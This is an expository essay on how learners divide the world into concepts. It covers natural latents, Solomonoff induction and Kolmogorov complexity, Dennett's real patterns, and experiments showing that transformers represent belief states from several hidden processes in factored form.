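The theorem tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed in 2024 that it doesn't similarly tolerate small differences between the two learners' predictions. For example, suppose a cable receives a message of a million random bits at one end and puts out a million bits at the other. Alice is nearly sure that the cable is broken and its output is unrelated to the message, while Bob is nearly sure that it works perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰.

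The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is only about 50 bits, which is very little compared with the million bits in the message. Fifty bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind. But for Alice, a constant, which carries no information about the data, is a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit, because the two ends share practically no information. For Bob, the whole million-bit message is a natural latent to about the same accuracy.

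Some readers of the post doubted that this was a fault, because scientists with two rival theories of the brain may change their whole way of describing it after a single decisive experiment whose result might take only a few bits to report. Another suggestion was that a sensible agent would keep both ontologies and assign a probability to each, instead of looking for one latent variable that covers both. The post itself considered other ways to measure the difference and additional requirements for natural latents. A month later it added a limit, which it called mediocre, on how far certain latent variables can diverge when two distributions are close. The limit gets looser as the number of observables grows.

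### A proof, its failure and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that once we know one part, the other adds nothing about the variable. Neither part has to reveal the variable itself. A commenter on their work gave the example of a bathroom where the temperature determines whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples. She knows only which side of a threshold it is on.

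Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent. They call a variable a deterministic natural latent if each part reveals it. The deterministic kind gives a much cleaner guarantee, but in the forum version of *Natural Latents* they worried that it might be too narrow to apply to the real world. So they conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would be the side of the threshold. The exact case is easy to prove, because there the stochastic variable can only be a deterministic one with irrelevant noise attached.

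In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of the approximate case, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". One step replaced the latent variable with a fresh random draw that depends on only one of the two parts. They thought they had shown that this would make the redundancy error at most a few times larger. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found distributions in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then others in which it grew without limit, so Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof.

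The repairs came in stages. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, showed that the faulty step works if one measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives little weight to outcomes that the first distribution makes rare, even if the second makes them common, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats both distributions alike. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, no error after the redraw exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. Its square root also behaves like an ordinary distance, and its value reflects how well a sample distinguishes the two distributions. Lorell was still unsure whether to switch to it everywhere, and wanted a more solid justification first.

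*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* examines the errors of the simplest deterministic variables. If the variable copies X₁ or X₂, its only error is the uncertainty that remains about that part once the other is known. If it is a constant, its only error is the information that the two parts share. For the keeper's lamp and door, a copy of the lamp has an error of 0.68 bits and a constant has an error of 0.32 bits. In the families of distributions that Gillen and Harwood tested numerically, the best deterministic variable never had more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one.

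*Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, which appeared in August 2026, gives a new proof about the sum of the errors. A comment on it explains why we can't prove much more. Suppose a stochastic variable for the keeper's hut reports the lamp's state on a random 1% of evenings and is blank on the rest. It mediates very slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error is only 0.0068 bits. A deterministic variable has to sort the four situations into fixed groups. If it must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, a constant won't do, and every other grouping has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits in total, a hundred times as much. We can make this ratio as large as we like by making the reports rarer. If we compare only the sums of the errors, the constant does slightly better than the stochastic variable and the problem disappears. How best to measure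 the errors and how to treat learners whose predictions only nearly agree are both open questions.

### Three grounds for preferring an ontology

A guarantee of translation is one possible reason for a learner to divide the world one way rather than another. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, Wentworth (2025) asked why a water bottle seems a natural thing to single out when its left half doesn't. He distinguished three kinds of answer, based on translatability, the structure of the environment and the structure of minds.

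Translatability is useful to any agent that has to communicate. It is also useful to a solitary learner, whose goals should still make sense after it revises its model, much as Newton's gravity survives within general relativity as a good approximation. But the theorem guarantees translation only into later models that agree about the data and explain everything the chosen parts share. It also doesn't explain why an agent would have separate concepts for separate things. A reply to Wentworth's post suggested that an agent has them because it needs different information on different occasions, and separate concepts let it retrieve only what it needs.

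An explanation based on the environment would show why some information is useful to almost any agent. In a gas, chaos soon destroys nearly all information about the molecules' starting positions, apart from summaries such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" generalises this by showing that information passing through many stages is lost unless the stages preserve it almost perfectly. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* draws the strong conclusion from such considerations that "you don't get to choose the ontology", because the environment determines it and effective agents will converge on it.

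The visitor's hut supports part of that claim. If the visitor comes every night, the agreement between lamp and door is the only thing about the first evening that anyone could still find out a year later. This matches the answer from translatability, provided that the parts are evenings. But the telephone theorem identifies what lasts without determining how to divide it up. If temperature and pressure both last, so do their product and their ratio, and a physicist could keep either pair. The same reply to Wentworth described the decomposition of a world model as a degree of freedom beyond the model itself, and raised the question of what makes something the same object at two different times.

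The argument from the structure of minds depends on how learning works. Wentworth conjectures that in most of the settings that let a neural network perform well on a task, its parts pass information to each other in much the same form, so training would usually produce that form. He allowed that this might be false. Ziyin and Chuang provide some support for convergence. They studied networks in which every layer only computes weighted sums, and they explain a proof that two such networks, with different sizes and different training data, end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, even though most of the settings that perform equally well don't have this property. The usual training method, which adjusts the network in small steps on random samples of data, therefore rules out many of the settings that fit the data.

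However, the representations match only up to a rotation, and rotation is what the two psychologists disagreed about. Two matching networks could still have different axes, one with an axis for "verbal ability" and the other with an axis for "general ability". Judging from the proof, even this match can fail in at least six ways. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger networks favour particular factors.

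The first reply was least hopeful about minds, arguing that people regroup their concepts according to context, so the fixed channels inside a network may not correspond to anything a person would call a concept. A second reply proposed a fourth ground, how easy a model is to understand. Two programs can behave identically even if one is a tangle of long functions with duplicated parts and the other has a separate short function for each job. Even a superintelligent programmer, the reply suggested, would rather reason about the tidy one. It conceded that training for performance does not particularly favor a tidy network, unless the network has to examine itself. The preference for tidiness may belong mostly to people trying to work out what the network is doing.

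## A learner whose hypotheses are programs

In 1960 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose hypotheses are all the programs that a general-purpose computer can run. Unlike the watcher at the hut, this learner doesn't start with a model that somebody has already divided into parts like the keeper, the lamp and the door.

The data arrive as a string of bits. The learner runs every program and keeps those whose output begins with the data so far. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2 to the power of −L, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. To predict the next bit, the learner compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 1 with the total weight of those that continue with 0. Suppose only three programs fit the data. One is 20 bits long and continues with 1, and the other two are 22 bits long and continue with 0. Each of the longer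 programs has a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so the probability of a 1 is two thirds. When the next bit arrives, the learner drops the programs that got it wrong. This procedure applies Bayes's theorem with starting probabilities that favour short programs.

The forum reply that equated a Bayesian learner's ontology with its latent variables also equated a program's ontology with its variables and functions. It credited this idea to some combination of Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, and the philosopher Steve Petersen. A program that predicts the evenings at the hut might define a variable for the keeper and a function that computes the lamp's state from it. On this proposal, each hypothesis has its own ontology, so Solomonoff's learner has as many ontologies as it has programs that still fit the data.

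### Two programs for the squares

Suppose the data are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16. One program keeps a counter, prints the counter multiplied by itself, adds one to the counter and repeats. Another keeps a running total and an odd number. It prints the total, adds the odd number to it, increases the odd number by two and repeats.

| Output | Squaring program: counter | Adding program: total | Adding program: odd number |
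|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 9 |

The two programs are about equally long and always produce the same outputs, but they have different variables. The squaring program has a counter and a function for multiplying, and the adding program has neither. They are the same as categorisers, because each program enters a new internal state at every stage of the sequence. The adding program's two variables are not factors in the strict sense, since the odd number is always 7 when the total is 9.

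Changing a variable partway through a run reveals the difference between the two programs. If someone pauses the adding program just after it prints 9 and raises the total by one, it continues with 17, 26 and 37, the squares plus one. If they instead raise the odd number from 7 to 9, it continues with 18, 29 and 42. No change to the squaring program's counter produces either sequence. Someone who can open the program can therefore find out which variables it has, which isn't possible from the output alone.

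More data won't help Solomonoff's learner choose between the squaring program and the adding program, because both print the same numbers. If the squaring program is three bits shorter, it starts with eight times the weight and keeps that advantage however many squares arrive. The learner can, however, reject a program that prints n² + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), because its output starts with 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 but continues with 145 instead of 25.

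Even the three bits depend on the programming language. In a language without multiplication, the squaring program has to multiply by repeated addition, so the adding program is shorter. Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator he began designing in the 1820s, made tables of squares by the adding method because it couldn't multiply.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, recalls a similar case. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do, but they interpret it as two different Turing machines (abstract computers with a table of rules) and disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett holds that there is no answer to which Turing machine it really is. That is plausible if the machine's behaviour is all the evidence there could be, but less plausible for the squares, where someone can find the odd number in memory and change it.

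### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Write K_U(x) for the complexity of the string x on computer U. If U can imitate another computer V by running an emulator c bits long, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

because U can run the emulator followed by V's shortest program. The constant c is the same for every string, so the choice of computer makes little difference to the complexity of very long strings. It can make all the difference to the squares. An emulator may take thousands of bits, and the two programs differ by a few.

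*Composition as pattern* (Petersen 2018) shows how bad this dependence can get. For any finite string, we can build a computer that prints the string whenever the input begins with 1. If the input begins with 0, the computer drops the 0 and runs the rest as an ordinary program. On this computer, the string has a complexity of one bit, and every other program is only one bit longer than before.

Petersen answers that a small computer is more natural than one with a long string wired into it, and he cites the standard textbook, which recommends any small universal machine. He also compares complexity to velocity, which is always relative but causes no confusion when everyone uses the same frame of reference. Members of one species have similar brains, and he expects evolution to eliminate peculiar architectures. These replies deal with the rigged computer, but they don't settle whether multiplication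 should be built in, so the ontology of the squares remains open.

The complexity of a string also doesn't describe the structure of its shortest program, because it is only that program's length. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* makes this complaint about the theory of description length in general, which typically treats programs as black boxes. In its example, a customer points at one drink and a bartender points at another of the same kind. If both are Solomonoff's learners, the customer gets what he expected only if the categories inside their shortest programs roughly match, and the programs' lengths don't show whether they do.

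### Why noise adds length but little ontology

The results of 1,000 coin tosses can be recorded as 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records and far fewer short programs, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. For nearly all the others, a programmer can do no better than to write "print" followed by the record. That program is about as long as a program for 1,000 bits ever needs to be, yet it defines no useful variables or functions. Complexity therefore doesn't measure how rich an ontology is, since a page of coin tosses has higher complexity than a page of physics but a poorer ontology.

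The usual remedy is to split the description in two. Its first part specifies a set S of strings that includes x, and its second part specifies which member of S x is. A set with |S| members needs log₂|S| bits for this, so the total is

K(S) + log₂|S|.

If the total, K(S) + log₂|S|, is about as small as K(x), the set S captures all the regularity in x, and statisticians call it a sufficient statistic. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. Its complexity, K(S), measures the structure in x, and log₂|S| measures the noise.

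For the coin tosses, the simplest set contains every string of 1,000 bits. Specifying it takes very few bits, so nearly the whole description is noise. Now suppose a watcher records the lamp and the door on 500 evenings. The lamp is on or off at random, and the door always agrees with it. Her record also has 1,000 bits, but S is now the set of records in which lamp and door always agree. This set has 2⁵⁰⁰ members, so the noise is 500 bits and the structure is one short rule.

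The split depends on describing one particular record exactly. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that it is easier to produce records that only have the same statistics, since one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

A third measure, logical depth, is roughly the time that the shortest program takes to run. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed it in 1988. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows why time matters. It uses a grid of cells that are on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. A short program can contain these rules and a small starting pattern, but it may have to run for a very long time to compute the grid after a billion steps.

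| Record of 1,000 bits | Shortest program | Structure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | very short | very short | short |
| Coin tosses | about 1,000 bits | very short | short |
| Lamp and door always agree | about 500 bits | short | short |
| Part of a Life grid after a billion steps | short | short | long, if there is no shortcut |

None of the three measures counts variables. The squaring and adding programs print the same sequence, so any measure that depends only on the sequence has the same value for both. Depth can also be large when the ontology is small, because a program can repeat one operation on one variable a billion times.

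### When compression earns a thing its place

A thing may still belong in an ontology because it makes the description shorter. Dennett proposed this test in *Real Patterns*, where a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone can find that description. His examples are pictures of 900 black or white dots, made by printing vertical bars and then adding noise. In one picture, a quarter of the dots are wrong. Listing which 225 dots those are takes about 725 bits, and describing the bars takes a few dozen more. A copy takes 900 bits, so using the bars still saves more than 100, though with enough noise it would save nothing.

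By the same test, the Game of Life contains objects that are not part of its rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves, but an observer who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where one will be in 4,000 steps without calculating any cell, provided nothing gets in its way. People have shown that gliders and other patterns could form a working computer of about ten trillion cells. Dennett says that if that computer played chess, an observer could predict it best by thinking in terms of chess positions and moves instead of gliders.

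Different observers may prefer different patterns. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of the patterns real.

Petersen's condition is stricter. He asks when several things together make up a further thing, and answers that they do so only if the best compression of the whole scene refers to them as a unit. Consider a lump of clay on a table. Clay has a regular structure, and so does wood, so a program can describe each concisely. Describing them as one object saves nothing:

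K(table and clay) = K(table) + K(clay) + c,

where c is the cost of joining the two descriptions. A programmer would likewise not write a subroutine that only calls two others once each. So there is a table and a lump, but no table-lump. The left half of the lump is not a separate object either, because the description of clay already covers it. But if somebody builds a pyramid of identical blocks, the best program describes a block once and then lists positions, so both the blocks and the pyramid count as objects.

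Petersen's theory has some odd implications. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen once pushed two quarters together on a table and asked Petersen whether he had just made a new thing. The theory implies that he had. Petersen accepts this as a minor drawback, and adds that van Inwagen's theory implies that quarters don't exist, because it holds that only living things have parts.

When the learner has more data to explain, the same test gives a reason to prefer one program for the squares over another. If the data also include the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, the learner can define multiplication once and use it for both sequences. If they include 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, which comes from adding successive whole numbers, a shared function for running totals may save more. So the choice of variables depends on which other regularities the learner has to describe.

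McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this kind of dependence disqualifies compression as a test of what is real. Any data set can be written as the sum of a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers find several patterns in the height of the sea: a bulge at the equator from the earth's rotation, hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and small regional differences from winds and currents. When they study one of these patterns, they treat the others as noise. McAllister then imagines a structure that causes a pattern P in some data, where P gives the best compression. If the same structure is combined with other, suitably chosen causes, an unrelated pattern Q compresses the new data better, although the cause of P is still operating. McAllister concludes that no test separates real patterns from bogus ones, and that all patterns have an equal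 claim to be real.

But the suitably chosen causes have to produce something that resembles Q, or Q would not compress the data, so Q then has a cause. McAllister would agree, since he thinks that every pattern has one. His argument is a stronger objection to compression as a guide to what exists than to compression as an account of a learner's ontology. A learner can't keep endlessly many patterns, and it should keep those that shorten its description. It does follow that two learners in the same world may end up with different ontologies because different noise reached them.

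### Factoring several models at once

Compression can also show how pieces of data depend on one another. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) starts from a general principle: once we know all the direct causes of something, anything that is not one of its effects tells us nothing more about it. Statisticians apply this to random variables, but the paper also applies it to single strings, with program length in place of probability. Suppose that two monks each copy a manuscript and make their own mistakes. The shortest joint description gives the original, then each monk's mistakes:

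K(original, copy 1, copy 2) ≈ K(original) + K(copy 1 | original) + K(copy 2 | original),

where K(copy 1 | original) is the length of the shortest program that produces the copy from the original. Given the original, neither copy helps to describe the other. This is the algorithmic counterpart of conditional independence.

The condition assumes that someone has already divided the world into strings, much as a Bayesian network assumes a list of variables. In December 2025, Daniel C, a master's student in applied mathematics, proposed a way to do without that assumption in *Abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic Markov condition*. He factors a collection of whole world models. Suppose that two agents look at strawberries, and that f₁ and f₂ are the functions from what each agent sees to what it predicts. They share a concept if there are three functions g, h₁ and h₂ such that

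f₁(x) = h₁(g(x)),
f₂(x) = h₂(g(x)),
K(f₁, f₂) = K(g) + K(h₁) + K(h₂).

Here g computes what both agents need to know about the strawberries, and h₁ and h₂ compute each agent's own conclusions. The last line requires this split to be one of the shortest ways to describe both models together. If the agents shared a long calculation and g didn't include it, h₁ and h₂ would each have to repeat it, and the sum would be too large.

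The first two lines repeat the formula F(x) = R(O(x)), with one O for two agents. Having two agents rules out some trivial solutions, because g can't be one agent's final answer if the other needs something different. But the conditions still allow a trivial solution in which g computes both agents' final answers and h₁ and h₂ each pick out one. Its total length is almost that of the shortest joint description, and theorists in this field usually ignore such small differences. A further rule is needed to limit g to what both agents use, as redundancy does for natural latents.

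Daniel C grants that the behaviour of a single model doesn't determine its concepts, since the simplest account of that behaviour may be one undivided program. His proposal uses several models, but only their behaviour, so it treats the squaring and adding programs as the same model. The proposal that began with Demski and Petersen gives them different ontologies.

The several models could also be rival hypotheses held by one learner. "Strawberry" would then be a calculation that many of its hypotheses share. In a forum discussion of this idea, one critic argued that searching many detailed hypotheses for common parts would produce broken ontologies. He suspected that the common part is a more general hypothesis, which the learner had first and then copied into the detailed ones.

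### What people compute instead

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. The search program would be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. Solomonoff's predictions can't be computed exactly either, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a year will ever print another bit. The minimal sufficient statistic and logical depth are also impossible to compute exactly, because both depend on the shortest program. The same is true of the complexities in Daniel C's factorisation.

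People can find upper limits on a string's complexity. The length of any program that prints the string is one such limit, and file compressors such as zip provide limits quickly. These limits can be far above the true complexity. For example, a short program can print the first million digits of pi, but zip can use little about them to shorten the file except that there are only ten different digits.

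Statisticians more often use minimum description length, which Petersen calls Solomonoff induction's "more tractable cousin". They list some models in advance and choose the one with the smallest total of

L(model) + L(data given the model),

where L is the length in bits under an agreed code. A common rule of thumb charges ½ log₂ n bits for each probability estimated from n observations, which is about 5 bits for 1,000 evenings at the hut. With only the lamp and the door to explain, the model with a keeper needs two more probabilities than a plain table and predicts no better, so the keeper adds about 10 bits and saves nothing. With ten signs of his presence, the model with a keeper needs about a thousand fewer, so he easily earns his place. But the method compares only the models on the list, and a statistician who never thinks of a keeper won't find one this way.

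## A small transformer trained on several hidden processes at once

Unlike the squaring program, a trained neural network has no readable list of variables. But experimenters can choose the process that generates the training data, work out which quantities a perfect predictor would have to track, and look for them in the network.

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which can be pieces of words or arbitrary symbols, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. At each position, every layer computes something from the lists at that position and earlier ones, and adds the result to that position's list. This running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Training uses only the tokens, with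 no information about what produced them, and adjusts the network's settings a little at a time to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

### What a perfect predictor has to track

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between states nobody sees and emits a symbol at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle.

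A reader who knows this rule but starts in the middle still has to work out where in the cycle the process is. Her belief state consists of the probabilities of the three hidden states, given what she has read. Write b(i) for the probability of state i, and T(i, j) for the probability that the process, when in state i, emits the symbol she has just read and moves to state j. Her new probability for state j is

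b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, j) / Σᵢ,ₖ b(i) T(i, k),

which is Bayes's theorem combined with one step of the process.

| Read so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

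Three of these belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after. A reader who kept only her prediction for the next symbol would lose information she needs to predict later symbols.

A perfect predictor has to group together histories that lead to the same predictions about the whole future, as the model of the hidden coin did. In 1989, the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a measure of this partition called statistical complexity, which is the entropy of the groups' long-run frequencies. In the example, the reader always knows her place in the cycle after three symbols. From then on, she is in each of three groups a third of the time, so the statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For coin tosses it is zero, because no history changes the prediction, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is highest for coin tosses.

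Statistical complexity is an entropy, so it doesn't show whether the groups divide into separate variables. It can also be infinite, since a process with only three hidden states may lead to infinitely many belief states. The experiments with transformers therefore count dimensions, which are the separate numbers needed to record a belief state in the network's activity.

### A fractal in the activity

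Shai and colleagues tested whether belief states appear in a transformer by training one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. With the settings of a later experiment, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2.

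Suppose all three states are equally probable at first. After an A, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If a B follows, they become 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, any two determine the third, and each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each new letter shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs and shifts it towards one corner. Repeating this with three letters produces smaller copies of the pattern inside each copy, so the belief states form a fractal.

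The network's residual stream had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map, a set of weighted sums, from those numbers to the belief state that a perfect predictor would have had at the same point. The map picked out a two-dimensional slice of the activity, and the points in that slice formed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

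The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could recover these belief states from the activity of all the layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between points in that activity closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network distinguishes between histories even when its next output doesn't depend on the difference, though the distinction may disappear before the last layer. Mateusz Piotrowski and others have since begun to work out how the layers compute the belief states.

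### Five processes in one token

Studying factors requires more than one process, so Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five side by side. Three were copies of Mess3, each emitting one of three symbols, and the other two were Bloch Walks, each emitting one of four. No finite set of hidden states can generate a Bloch Walk, but a perfect predictor needs to track only two numbers for each.

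At every step the experimenters merged the five symbols into one token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and each had its own number. In one numbering, the symbols 2, 0, 1, 3, 2 become token 308. Changing only the first symbol to 1 gives token 307, and changing only the last to 1 gives token 200. The network receives these numbers as unrelated labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 307 and 308 share four symbols. The network has to learn any division into five parts itself.

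The network could record its beliefs in two ways. Suppose that a watcher who can't see the hut keeps track of the probable state of the lamp and the door. With a probability for each of the four situations, she needs three numbers, because the fourth follows from the others. If the lamp and the door are independent given everything she has heard, two numbers are enough, one for the lamp and one for the door. For N processes whose belief states each have d probabilities or equivalent numbers, the two methods need

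joint: dᴺ − 1 dimensions,
factored: N(d − 1) dimensions.

Each of the five processes has d = 3, so a joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. A sixth such process would raise these numbers to 728 and 12. As long as the processes remain independent given the tokens so far, the factored form loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint probabilities.

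Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 120 numbers on sequences of eight tokens. They counted how many perpendicular directions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activity. The count was about 100 before training, soon fell below 10, then rose and settled at 11. By the same measure, a perfectly factored representation would need 10 directions and a joint one would need 135. The joint representation has 242 dimensions in total, but the ones that vary least fall outside the 95%.

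Lack of space may be part of why this network factored its beliefs, since a residual stream of 120 numbers can't hold 242 dimensions, or even 135. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Shai and colleagues also trained networks with residual streams of up to 480 numbers, where the joint form would fit, and these also used roughly as many dimensions as the factored form needs.

### Are the five parts separate?

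A network with 11 active dimensions might still represent the five processes along shared directions. Linear maps accurately recovered the belief states of all five, but they could have done so even if it did.

To test this, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four sequences fixed, and counted the directions in which the activity changed. They repeated this for each process. If no two processes share a direction, the five counts should add up to the count for all the data together. After training, the five counts added up to 14 and the combined count was 12, so the separation was close but not exact. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined count.

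Shai and colleagues also measured the angles between the directions, because adding up dimensions can't show that they are perpendicular. Two lines that cross at a narrow angle also span two dimensions. Over training, the two main directions for each process became nearly perpendicular to those for every other process, but the remaining directions, which carried little of the variation, did not.

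The separation begins before the first layer. A transformer starts by looking up a learned list of numbers for each token, and in the trained network these 432 lists varied in only about 12 dimensions. Encoding the five processes separately would take 12 dimensions, two for each of the three processes with three symbols and three for each of the two with four. In effect, the network had learned from the order of the tokens alone which ones share a symbol.

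This answers two of the questions about the hut's devices. The network separates the processes in its own activity, without an observer imposing the separation. The division also matches the one in the data, although the training procedure didn't specify it. However, each process's belief state in these experiments corresponds exactly to a prediction about its next symbol, so the network might hold five predictions about symbols rather than five sets of beliefs about hidden states. Only the earlier experiment with the random bits distinguishes these two possibilities.

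### A factored form that costs accuracy

The factored form is also exact for some processes that influence one another. Shai and colleagues linked the five processes in a chain, so that each one's symbol affected how the next one behaved. An observer who has seen the symbols knows exactly how each process influenced the next, and so can still keep a separate belief about each process. The network again settled at 10 dimensions.

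Noise breaks the independence. In another series of experiments, a random token replaced the true one with probability ε, and nothing marked the replacement. In the hut, suppose all four situations are equally probable and a messenger reports "on, open". Half the time he tells the truth, and half the time he picks one of the four situations at random. "On, open" now has a probability of 0.625, and each of the other situations has 0.125. The lamp is on with probability 0.75 and the door is open with probability 0.75, but multiplying these gives about 0.56, not 0.625. If the watcher then finds the door closed, she knows the messenger picked his report at random, and the lamp's probability of being on falls to 0.5. A watcher who keeps only the two separate probabilities can't make that revision, because she has lost the roughly 0.07 bits of information that the lamp and door share.

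The transformers trained on five processes, at seven noise levels from ε = 0.001 to ε = 0.5, could also use either the factored or the joint form. At every level, the activity first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near 10 dimensions when there was little noise, but with more noise it slowly spread into others as training continued, and the predictions improved. Even when half the tokens were random, the final pattern of variation was closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

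Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers are biased towards factoring, because they pass through the factored form even when it makes their predictions worse than they could be. A more modest reading is that a learner that improves in small steps might learn the separate beliefs first, without any special tendency to factor, because they account for most of what can be predicted and the links between them add only a little more. On either reading, how long the network trains partly determines which ontology an experimenter finds in it.

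The results were weaker for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. A simple recurrent network with a memory of 32 numbers used about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, and one with 64 numbers used about 16. Neither had room for the joint form, so these results give little evidence about which form the networks prefer. A network with a memory of 256 numbers did have room, and its pattern was still much closer to the factored prediction. LSTMs, recurrent networks that also learn what to keep in memory, spread their activity over more dimensions even when they were small. A linear map could read the five belief states from all the networks, but the sharp drop to ten dimensions may partly depend on the transformer's design.

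### Changing one belief and not the other

The evidence so far concerns what the activity contains, but Ehrlich and colleagues also changed the activity to see whether the output depends on it. Their data came from agents that exchange symbols. Each agent receives a symbol, updates its hidden memory and emits a symbol that the other agent receives. They proved that beliefs about two such agents stay separate as long as the observer sees all the symbols that pass between them, even though the symbols make each agent's behaviour depend on the other's.

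They trained a transformer on the exchange and fitted a linear map from the two belief states to the activity after the last layer. This map shows how the activity changes when one belief changes. To replace the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence, they added the corresponding change to the activity. They then compared the network's output with the prediction that Bayes's theorem gives if that belief alone is different. Their score is

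1 − D(edited output, target) / D(unedited output, target),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of 0 means that the edit brought the output no closer to the target, and 1 means that it reached it. For their main pair of agents, the edits closed about 98% of the gap. A partial edit, which moved the belief only some of the way, moved the output by the right amount too.

This is the kind of test needed in the example of the bell in the hut, but Ehrlich and colleagues made the edit after the last layer. The test therefore shows that the network's output depends on the two beliefs separately, but not how the earlier layers update them.

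The edits also failed for some agents. When one of the pair was a particular two-state process, which emits one of its symbols only as it returns to its starting state, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases. In the fourth, the output ended up 41% further from the target than it was without the edit. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. They also couldn't make the edits by running a fitted probe backwards, because a probe may read a belief from directions that correlate with it but have little influence on the output.

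### More agents, and agents out of sight

Ehrlich and colleagues then arranged N agents in a ring, with each passing its symbols to the next, as in the game of telephone. For each agent, an observer has to track its memory, which has three states, and its most recent symbol, which has three possible values. That makes nine combinations, so a belief about one agent takes eight free numbers. Beliefs about the whole ring need 8N dimensions in factored form and 9ᴺ − 1 in joint form.

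| Agents | Factored limit | Joint limit | Joint beliefs, dimensions for 95% of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

The limits exaggerate the contrast, because the beliefs that occur fill only a small part of the available space. The last column gives the joint figure that is comparable with measurements on a network. By the same measure, factored beliefs need between a half and a tenth as many dimensions. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions in the transformers' activity was within one of the factored count. That number hardly changed when Ehrlich and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the residual stream, so it appears to reflect the process more than the size of the network.

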